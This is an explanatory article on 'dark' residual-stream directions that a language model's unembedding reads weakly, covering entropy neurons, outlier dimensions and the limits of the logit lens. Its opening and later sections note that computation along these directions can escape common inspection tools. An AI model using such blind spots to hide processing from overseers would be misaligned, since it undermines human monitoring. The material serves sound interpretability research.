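# Dark subspaces in transformer residual streams and what computation hides there

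## The residual stream and the directions the unembedding barely reads

A dark subspace is a set of directions in a transformer language model's residual stream that have little direct effect on the model's next-word scores. The residual stream is the long list of numbers that holds the model's working state. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns that list into one score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. The matrix amplifies some directions strongly and others weakly. Researchers often inspect a model by applying the unembedding to its intermediate states, but this reveals little of what lies along the weakly amplified directions.

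*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) introduced the name by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. Cancedda had suspected that models might store long-range information in these directions, where it would not disturb the next prediction. The experiments pointed instead to a supporting role in the attention mechanism. Later work linked the same directions to a model's confidence and its use of context. They matter for AI safety because a common inspection tool would partly miss any relevant processing a model did there.

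### How a transformer builds up its state

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each input token in an embedding matrix to get a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, has a width of 768. Meta's Llama 2 models have widths of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192.

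The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it, so the state after L layers is a plain sum:

x_L = x_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

Here x_0 is the embedding, and a and m are the attention and MLP outputs. This running sum is the residual stream, and there is one for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer multiplies the stream by one matrix to get its input, then multiplies its result by another matrix and adds it back. What a layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some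 neurons and attention heads do this.

Space in the residual stream is scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that in wide models the embedding and unembedding mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another.

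Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. For the current token i and an earlier token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by the square root of the head's width. The softmax function then turns these scores s into weights:

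A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream of the current token. A mask restricts the average to the current token and those before it. The weights are always positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between scores, so a head cannot switch off by giving every token a low score.

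The MLP computes W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out separately at each position, where σ is a simple nonlinear function and the b terms are learned offsets. Each number σ produces is a neuron, which writes in the direction given by the matching column of W_out.

### Normalisation and the unembedding

Every block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, and so does the unembedding. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, write as

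LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

The formula subtracts the average of the d coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ and adds a learned offset β. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Llama and Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and the offset:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

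Both versions discard the overall length of the state and keep its direction.

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each vocabulary token and one column for each dimension of the stream. The dot product of a row with the normalised final state is that token's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the tokens that actually come next. W_U has far more rows than columns, with 50,257 rows and 768 columns in GPT-2 Small, and 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns in Llama-3.1-8B. Most researchers multiply the normalisation's scale weights γ into the columns of W_U before they analyse it, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

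### Tools for looking inside

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and W_U directly to an intermediate state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the result pseudo-logits, the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. The tuned lens refines this method by first passing the state through a learned linear map with an offset, a separate one for each layer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict some property of the input. If the probe succeeds, the states carry that information, but the model may not use it. Ablation tests whether the model uses something by removing it, for example by fixing a neuron at its average value, and measuring how much the output changes.

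A swap test replaces one component of a state with the same component from another text or position. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) keep the visible part of a state, insert the dark part of a different one and rescale the sum to the original state's length. As a control, they repeat the swap in a middle part of the spectrum, chosen so that it does equal damage to prediction on ordinary text. Swapping a component can have a different effect from removing it. If the component is the same in every text, removing it may severely impair the model, while swapping it has no effect.

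### The singular values of the unembedding

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into independent channels. For the unembedding it reads W_U = UΣVᵀ. The columns v_1, …, v_d of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions of the residual stream, each of length one. The columns u_1, …, u_d of U are patterns over the vocabulary, and Σ holds the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_d ≥ 0. Written out for a normalised state h (leaving offsets aside), the logits are

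W_U h = σ_1 (v_1·h) u_1 + σ_2 (v_2·h) u_2 + … + σ_d (v_d·h) u_d

The unembedding matrix multiplies the component of h along v_i by σ_i and adds that multiple of u_i to the logits. A unit step along v_i therefore moves the logit vector by a distance of σ_i.

In Llama 2 13B, Cancedda found one very large singular value, whose direction closely tracks how common each token is. The other values form a long tail that drops only at the very end. Cancedda sorted the right singular vectors by singular value and divided them into twenty equal bands. The last band, which contains the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values (256 of 5,120), spans the dark subspace.

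These directions have little effect on the logits, but W_U maps almost none of them exactly to zero. It maps a nonzero state to zero only if that state is perpendicular to every row of the matrix. In GPT-2 Small that means 50,257 conditions on 768 numbers, which a nonzero state can meet only if all the rows lie in a space of fewer than 768 dimensions. Nothing in training normally makes this hold exactly. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) relies on the same fact. When the vocabulary is at least as large as the width and the matrix has full rank, an inverse maps the logits back to the state without loss. Someone with the complete logits at unlimited precision could therefore recover even the dark part of the normalised final state, although it contributes little to the logits compared with the rest.

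Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the softmax. A direction of the stream that raised all logits equally would therefore not affect the probabilities, however large its singular value. Stolfo and colleagues remove this shared component before the singular value decomposition by subtracting from each column of W_U its average over the vocabulary. Cancedda did not, so the published versions of the dark subspace differ slightly.

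LayerNorm creates the other exception. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes any component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) before W_U is applied. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so Llama and Qwen have no such direction. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) therefore counts 4,095 usable directions in Pythia-6.9B, which uses LayerNorm, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The bottom 5% is 205 directions in both models.

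Some models come close to having a true null space. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues saw the singular values fall sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. They call this the effective null space and find it striking because keeping it slightly reduces the model's expressive range. Dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the state during training, may be one cause. Of two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had lower singular values, most clearly among the ten or so smallest. For other models, Stolfo and colleagues took the bottom 1% of directions. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gives a separate null space dimension for each model it covers.

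In most models, the singular values do not drop sharply where the dark subspace begins. Xu examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families and found that the largest singular value inside the 5% band was within 0.3% of the next one outside it. The mean square of the values inside the band was 0.31 to 0.41 of the average over all directions, so a typical dark direction still moves the logits 56 to 64% as far as a typical direction does. Only the two Qwen models had near-zero values in the band, two in one model and three in the other, and those came from a few coordinates where the normalisation weight γ is close to zero.

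The cut at 5% is therefore a convention, and published work uses several others.

| Work | Model | Width | Cut | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancedda | Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | lowest 5% | 256 |
| Xu | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | lowest 5% | 205 |
| Kuleshova and colleagues, swap tests | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | lowest 5% | 205 |
| Kuleshova and colleagues, rule of thumb for their error detector | any | d | lowest 1.5–3% | 0.015d–0.03d |
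| Stolfo and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | lowest 1% | 40 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 768 | values near zero | 12 |

A finding about the dozen directions that GPT-2 Small's unembedding barely reads may not apply to the 205 directions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama's unembedding reads only weakly.

### How much of a state is dark

Let P be the projection onto the dark subspace. It splits a state h into a dark part Ph and a visible part h − Ph, which are perpendicular. Two measures of their relative size are in use. Kuleshova and colleagues divide the length of the dark part by the length of the whole state, a quantity they call the Dark Matter Ratio and which appears below as the dark share, s. Cancedda divides by the length of the visible part instead, which gives a ratio r:

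s = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖  and  r = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h − Ph‖

By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole, so each measure determines the other:

s = r / √(1 + r²)  and  r = s / √(1 − s²)

The share runs from 0 to 1, while the ratio has no upper limit. In Llama 2 13B, Cancedda found that the average ratio over all token positions except the first stayed below 0.75 at every layer examined. A ratio of 0.75 corresponds to a dark share of 0.6.

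That number means little without a baseline. Consider a random vector in a model of width 4,096 with a 205-dimensional dark subspace. On average, the vector's squared length is spread evenly over the 4,096 perpendicular directions, so 205/4,096, or 5%, of it lies in the dark subspace. The dark share is a ratio of lengths, not squared lengths, so its baseline is about √0.05 = 0.22. With this many dimensions, the standard deviation of the share is only about 0.01, so a measured share of 0.3 is far above chance, even though "30% dark" sounds modest. The baseline also depends on the cut. It is 0.10 for a subspace of 40 directions, so the same share reported by two studies with different cuts is not the same result.

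Real states often exceed the baseline by a wide margin. Xu found that the lowest 5% of directions of the raw unembedding, without γ multiplied in, held on average 24% of the normalised final state's squared length in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. The corresponding dark shares are roughly 0.49, 0.69 and 0.83. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of units active on a large share of tokens, also starts from the observation that the last singular directions account for a substantial part of the stream's length.

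However, a large dark component that stayed the same from one text to the next would raise the dark share everywhere but give later layers no information about the input. A few coordinates with extreme values can have the same effect, and this matters in the two Qwen models. When Xu replaced each text's component in the dark band with its average over many texts, about 40% of the squared length of that change lay in just two or three near-zero directions. A high dark share is therefore a reason to run a swap test, but it cannot replace the test.

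### Weakly read, off the answer, or unreportable

The word "dark" makes it easy to confuse three properties that internal content can have. The content may lie along directions that W_U amplifies weakly, it may have no bearing on the answer the model is about to give, or the model may be unable to report it when asked. Any of these can hold without the others.

How strongly the unembedding amplifies a direction depends only on the weights, so one can compute the singular values without running the model. How much a direction affects the current prediction also depends on the input, because the input determines which tokens are likely. After "She poured the milk into the", the words "cup" and "glass" may be about equally likely, and the prediction depends on the small difference between their logits. The logit of "parliament" can change a good deal with almost no effect on the prediction.

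Xu's mathematics makes the gap between the two precise. Suppose a change in the state moves the logit of each token t by δ_t. The singular values govern the sum of the squares of these movements (once the shared shift is out), in which every token in the vocabulary counts equally:

D = Σ_t δ_t²

The change in the predicted distribution, for small movements, is about half the variance of the same numbers with each token weighted by its probability p_t:

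F = ½ Σ_t p_t (δ_t − δ̄)², where δ̄ = Σ_t p_t δ_t

If "cup" and "glass" split the probability evenly, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely words also gives D = 2ε², but F is practically zero. So a direction can have a small singular value, because the vocabulary as a whole barely varies along it, and still separate the few likely tokens.

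In the replacement experiment just described, Xu compared averaging out the dark band with random changes of the same length. The dark change necessarily moved the logits less, yet it altered the prediction several times as much. It replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48% of texts, depending on the model, against 10 to 29% for the random changes. Xu also measured how much of the squared length of the difference between the top two tokens' unembedding rows lies in the dark band. The share was 18 to 28% on web text with little context and in instruction-tuned models, compared with 5% expected for a random direction. In another test, Xu replaced one text's dark component with that of a second text whose top token was the first text's runner-up. In nine of ten models, this shifted the balance toward the runner-up more than random replacements did.

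For the median text, losing the dark component did about as much harm as a random change, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the average excess in loss. These results cover only the final state of models with at most 8 billion parameters, but they show that a direction the unembedding reads weakly can still affect the answer.

Reportability is a property of the model's behaviour, so it is tested by asking the model. Content can be fully readable through W_U and still go unreported. *What do your logits know?* cites experiments in which the logit lens and the tuned lens recovered facts that a model had been instructed not to reveal. The facts could be decoded into vocabulary tokens in the middle layers but did not appear in the answer. It also follows from the architecture that a model can later put into words content that is only weakly readable through W_U at some layer.

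### Dark at one layer, spoken at a later one

W_U acts only after the last layer. Each block before it reads the stream through its own matrices, which need not be weak in the same directions as W_U. Information that W_U barely reads can therefore still affect the output through later layers. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 writes "the question asks for a capital city" along one of W_U's last singular directions. The logit lens at layer 5 shows almost no change. In layer 20, a neuron whose input weights point along the same direction becomes active and writes along the unembedding row for "Paris". From that layer on, the lens shows "Paris", and the model gives it as the answer.

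The weights of real models allow components to communicate through the dark subspace. Cancedda projected the matrices of the Llama 2 models onto the singular directions of W_U and found that components vary greatly in which directions they can read from and write to. Some attention heads in the 70B model can write into the dark subspace, and so can the first-layer MLP in the 13B model. *Talking Heads* documents a similar arrangement, in which early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out, though it does not refer to these subspaces as dark.

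A blank or nonsensical logit lens reading is therefore weak evidence about what a state contains, especially since darkness is only one possible cause. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points to another cause, representational drift, in which the same feature may take a different form at different layers. An early state can lie along directions that W_U amplifies strongly and still decode to nonsense because its layer represents features differently from the final layer. The logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

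*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes the probe gap as a measure of what the lens misses at a given layer. A small neural network learns a correction to the state, and the corrected state goes through W_U. The probe gap is the accuracy of this readout minus that of the plain lens. A large gap means that the information is present but not yet in a form W_U can use. The measure does not separate dark content from drifted content, and it may overstate both because a network with a hidden layer can do part of the computation itself.

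Switching to a different lens does not always reveal more. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) decodes computation that models perform across filler tokens, which have no content of their own. The method reads the residual stream through W_U, so it misses anything in the attention patterns or in directions perpendicular to the vocabulary projection. A Jacobian lens, which first maps a state forward by the average effect of the remaining layers, gave the same readout.

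After the final layer, a dark signal can affect the output only through the weak direct reading by W_U and through normalisation. If a state has a visible part of length 3, adding an orthogonal dark part of length 4 raises the total length from 3 to 5, so after normalisation the visible part is three fifths of its former size. If the dark part adds nothing to the logits directly, the differences between them shrink by 40%. The tokens keep their order, but their probabilities move closer together. Certain final-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, produce this effect by writing almost entirely into the effective null space.

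## How weakly read directions control the model's confidence

When a dark vector lengthens the final state, normalisation shrinks the logits, so the model becomes less confident, meaning it spreads its probability over more tokens. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, H = −Σ p_t log p_t. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

### Dividing by the length of the whole state

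Take a model with RMSNorm and a final state h. Leaving out the tiny constant ε and folding the scale weights γ into W_U, the logits are

z = √d · W_U h / ‖h‖

Now let a neuron add a vector n of length b that is perpendicular to h and that W_U maps to zero. The top of the fraction stays the same, since W_U(h + n) = W_U h. The bottom grows, because by Pythagoras ‖h + n‖ = √(‖h‖² + b²). The new logits are therefore

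z′ = z · ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + b²)

Suppose the logits of three tokens are 4, 2 and 0 and the state has length 10. A dark vector of length 10 multiplies every logit by 10/√200 = 0.71:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| After | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.768, 0.187, 0.045 | 0.66 |

The ranking is unchanged. The effect is the same as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.41, which divides all logits by 1.41.

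Short dark vectors barely change the logits. For small b the factor is about 1 − b²/(2‖h‖²), so in this example a vector of length 1 shrinks the logits by only 0.5%. A vector of length 5 shrinks them by 11%. If the state already has a dark component, a new vector pointing the same way has a larger effect. One pointing the opposite way cancels part of the existing component and makes the logits grow, so a neuron can raise the model's confidence as well as lower it.

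LayerNorm works the same way after it subtracts the mean, except that its learned offset β adds a fixed set of logits, W_U β, which the division does not scale. When the other logits shrink, these fixed logits have relatively more influence, and two tokens with nearly equal logits can swap ranks.

### Finding entropy neurons

According to Stolfo and colleagues, two earlier groups had noticed odd neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 models. One group guessed that these neurons added a constant bias. The other found that increasing their activation changed the output's entropy more than increasing the activation of other neurons, and named them entropy neurons. Neither group explained how the neurons worked.

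Two properties identify these neurons. Their output weights w are large, and they push all logits by nearly the same amount, which the softmax cancels. To measure the second property, Stolfo and colleagues take the cosine of the angle between w and each token's row r_t of the unembedding, then compute the variance over the vocabulary:

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ (r_t · w) / (‖r_t‖ ‖w‖) ]

A neuron with a low value may still help prediction, even though it appears to do nothing. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would have shrunk the neuron's weights if they did not help.

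To test whether the normalisation was responsible, the team ran two versions of an ablation on 25,600 tokens of web text. They first fixed a neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, which gave the total effect. They then repeated this while holding the LayerNorm denominator at its original value, which gave the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of the total.

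The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the effective null space, the dozen or so directions after the sharp drop in W_U's singular values. More generally, neurons with a larger share of their output weights in this space had more of their effect through LayerNorm.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where the direct effect was more than half the total.

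Lower confidence helps the model when its top prediction is wrong, because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. In the example above, the dark vector raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.26 if the top token is correct, but lowers it from 4.14 to 3.09 if the third token is. Stolfo and colleagues found that neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented very high losses on confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B had the same effect.

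### Entropy neurons on repeated text

Repetition makes a model very confident. After "Mr Smith" appears once, a second "Mr" makes "Smith" a likely next token. Induction heads produce this prediction by attending to the token that followed the earlier "Mr" and raising its logit.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model's loss and entropy fell in the second copy, and the activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Capping neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy made the model considerably more certain, reducing entropy by up to a further 70%. On natural text with repeated runs of six tokens, capping the neuron reduced entropy by up to 20%.

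Another neuron, 2870, is active mainly on the first few tokens of a repeated sequence. Copying is riskiest there, because a second "Mr" may introduce a different person.

The team also traced what activates neuron 2378. They forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, where such heads mostly attend when they have nothing to copy. The neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average no longer identifies the token to copy, so the neuron responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating. For most of the entropy neurons, the signal appears to arrive indirectly, through later MLPs and an attention head in the last layer.

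### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons that regulate confidence without using the null space. When the context gives little guidance, it is reasonable to predict each token in proportion to how often it occurs in the training text. In Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, the output moved closer to these frequencies as its entropy rose.

Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The team found them with another double ablation, which held fixed the logits' component along the vector of log frequencies. If a neuron's effect on the loss shrank under this constraint, the neuron had been affecting the loss through token frequency.

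The clearest example in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues' explanation is that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

The logit lens can detect these neurons because they change the logits directly. They may use the opposite end of the singular value spectrum from entropy neurons, since Cancedda found that the direction with the largest singular value in Llama 2 13B tracks token frequency.

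### Removing LayerNorm

If entropy neurons act through the division in the final LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from the GPT-2 family. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each state with a fixed average, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model between replacements. On filtered text, the final loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies by the same amount with LayerNorm left in place.

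In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons ranked highest as entropy neurons in the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. Fixing all three at their average values in the original model lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Doing the same in the LayerNorm-free model changed neither. The neurons there still had large weights and low logit variance, so the absence of LayerNorm's division is the natural explanation. In the control, fine-tuning alone weakened the effect but did not remove it, which slightly complicates this explanation.

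The LayerNorm-free models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Disabled entropy neurons are only part of the cause. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free version, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained.

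Ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL shifted confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. This is consistent with the scaling formula, since a neuron that cancels an existing dark component raises confidence. Baroni and colleagues did not establish whether this cancellation explains the GPT-2 XL result.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in direct logit attribution, a standard method that multiplies one component's output by W_U and treats the normalisation scale as constant. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, its estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect. In the LayerNorm-free version, where the scale is constant, the error was zero. A method that leaves out changes in the scale will miss most of an entropy neuron's effect.

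### Evidence from newer models

*Context Copying Modulation* extends the search for entropy neurons to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B, and repeats it in GPT-2. All five models have neurons with low logit variance that write mostly into the effective null space. But in Llama-3-8B these neurons have smaller weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron.

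The experiments used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", where the context contradicts what the model learned in training. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average values changed the source of the answer (context, memory or neither) in only 0.1 to 1.0% of prompts, though this was more than for most random sets of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither source switched to the context, against 0.2% for random sets. Answers from memory switched to the context no more often than with random sets, which weakens the claim that the neurons generally suppress copying.

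Rescaling alone cannot explain these switches. The models always chose the most probable token, and the ablated neurons were in the last layer, so multiplying all logits by the same positive number would not have changed any answer. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm and have no offset β that could reorder the tokens, so their switches must come from the small part of the neurons' output that W_U reads.

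Entropy neurons also seem to survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models, including Llama-3.1-8B, before and after this training. The two versions differ in confidence but have largely the same entropy neurons, with nearly the same ratio of weight size to logit variance, so the paper concludes that these neurons do not explain the difference. But this evidence comes from the weights, and the same neurons could be more or less active after training.

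Other components adjust confidence before the last layer. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the logit lens to every layer of several models answering multiple-choice questions. In Microsoft's Phi-2, accuracy on humanities questions levelled off at layer 26, but calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last three layers. Joshi and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy. However, some of the rise and fall in calibration error may come from representational drift rather than a correction of confidence.

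Ablation studies of entropy neurons cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the mechanism's importance in much larger models is unknown.

### One number per position

If W_U reads none of a dark vector, the vector affects the final output only by changing the length of the state, which rescales all the logits by the same factor. GPT-2 Small's effective null space has about a dozen dimensions and could hold a dozen separate numbers, but only their combined effect on this factor reaches the output. Two dark vectors of equal length that are perpendicular to the rest of the state give exactly the same probabilities, even if they point in different directions. Neither can make "cup" more likely than "glass" if it was less likely before.

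This factor has little effect on the text. If the model always picks the most probable token, the text does not change. If it samples, a smaller factor makes unlikely tokens appear more often. Even someone who sees the full logits can't work out the factor without knowing what the logits would have been without the dark vector.

The factor is also different from the confidence a model expresses in words, as in "I am 80% sure". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats entropy neurons as a way of calibrating output probabilities, and separately examines how a model arrives at the confidence it states. The model may derive this confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, or it may use separate internal signals. If it uses separate signals, a change made by entropy neurons might never affect the stated figure.

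The limit of one number is strict only for a true null space at the final step. The wider 5% band reaches the logits directly, which is how it could change the top token in Xu's experiments. Before the final step, later layers can also respond differently to different dark directions. Every block also normalises its input, so a large component in any direction shrinks everything else the next block reads, most of all at the few positions with massive activations.

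## Rogue dimensions and massive activations

In most transformer language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest. These outliers come in two kinds, which researchers have often conflated. A rogue dimension, also called an outlier dimension, is a coordinate with extreme values at most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value that appears in only a few coordinates and at only a few tokens, usually including the first. Both can make up most of a state vector's length, so they are easy to mistake for hidden content.

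### Coordinates that dominate similarity

Researchers often compare two internal states u and v by the cosine of the angle between them. This is a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If one coordinate is very large in every state, it dominates the cosine similarity between states. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in four early transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) and named them rogue dimensions. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and measured how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for over 99%, and the average similarity between two random tokens was 0.98.

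In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The vector formed by those 767 coordinates has a length of about 21. Two states that have only the large coordinate in common therefore have a cosine similarity of about 180²/(180² + 21²) = 0.99.

These large coordinates varied from token to token, so they affected which pairs were most alike, whereas a constant coordinate would only have raised all similarities. When Timkey and van Schijndel left out the top coordinate in XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's final layer, the new similarities explained 82% of the variance with one coordinate left out and 23% with three left out.

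These coordinates affected the models' predictions less than they affected similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how far the predicted distribution moved. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. In GPT-2, they zeroed each coordinate through LayerNorm's weight and offset, which apply after LayerNorm has used the coordinate to compute its scale. The test therefore leaves out any effect through the scale, which is how entropy neurons work.

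The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the states of tokens in the first position had an average pairwise similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 elsewhere.

A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities between words closer to human ratings in almost every layer. After standardisation, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers, so the rogue dimensions had been obscuring word meaning that was still there. Earlier studies had suggested that the last layers lose much of this meaning.

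### Outliers that favour common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for a function of these dimensions in eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate of the last layer as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that they help produce the output.

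In each text, the model read 100 words and predicted the first token of the next word. Setting Pythia-12B's 36 outlier coordinates to zero reduced its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. In Qwen-14B, zeroing 38 outlier coordinates reduced accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The outliers push the model towards common words. Pythia-12B predicted 11,116 different tokens across the test texts without them, compared with 7,504 with them. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers and zeroed everything else, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and chose "the" in 15,272 of the 50,000 texts. Predicting common words is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone account for 7.5% of the correct answers.

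The outliers' push toward common words hardly depends on context. Whether Pythia-12B was right or wrong to predict "States", its outliers still raised the logit of "the" by about 5, and the remaining coordinates had to outweigh them. The outliers also have fixed sources in the weights. In most of the models, the largest entries in the last MLP's output directions or in the final normalisation's weights fall on the same coordinates as the outliers. At step 500 of its training, Pythia-12B had only one outlier but was already over-predicting common words. Many outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, so the bias existed before them and later moved into their coordinates.

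Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions to the logits nearly cancelled, and removing them lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing them from Stable LM 12B lowered accuracy but made its predictions less varied. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that removing outliers made BERT predict common words more often, the opposite of the pattern in the five models. BERT is a different type of model, and that study defined outliers differently, so the two results may not conflict.

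Macocco and colleagues found that Pythia-12B predicts common tokens too often, and that removing the outlier dimensions reverses this tendency. Stolfo and colleagues' token frequency neurons seem to correct the same tendency, so they may be part of the same mechanism as the outlier dimensions, but Macocco and colleagues left that question open.

These outliers are large without being dark. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers contributed about as much to the logits of the tokens they favour as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. The size of a coordinate depends on the model's states, whereas its darkness depends only on W_U. A unit step along coordinate i moves the logits by column i of W_U, whose squared length is

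‖W_U e_i‖² = Σ_k σ_k² v_{k,i}²

Here e_i is the unit vector along coordinate i, and v_{k,i} is the i-th entry of the k-th right singular vector. Coordinate i is dark only if e_i lies mostly along singular vectors with small σ_k. Some large coordinates are dark, such as the few with near-zero normalisation weights in Xu's two Qwen models, so size alone does not show whether a coordinate is dark.

### Extreme values at a few tokens

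Massive activations are far larger and rarer than rogue dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely defined them as activations whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in their layer. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the four largest of some 40,000 values had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. In Llama 2 70B, some values exceeded 15,000.

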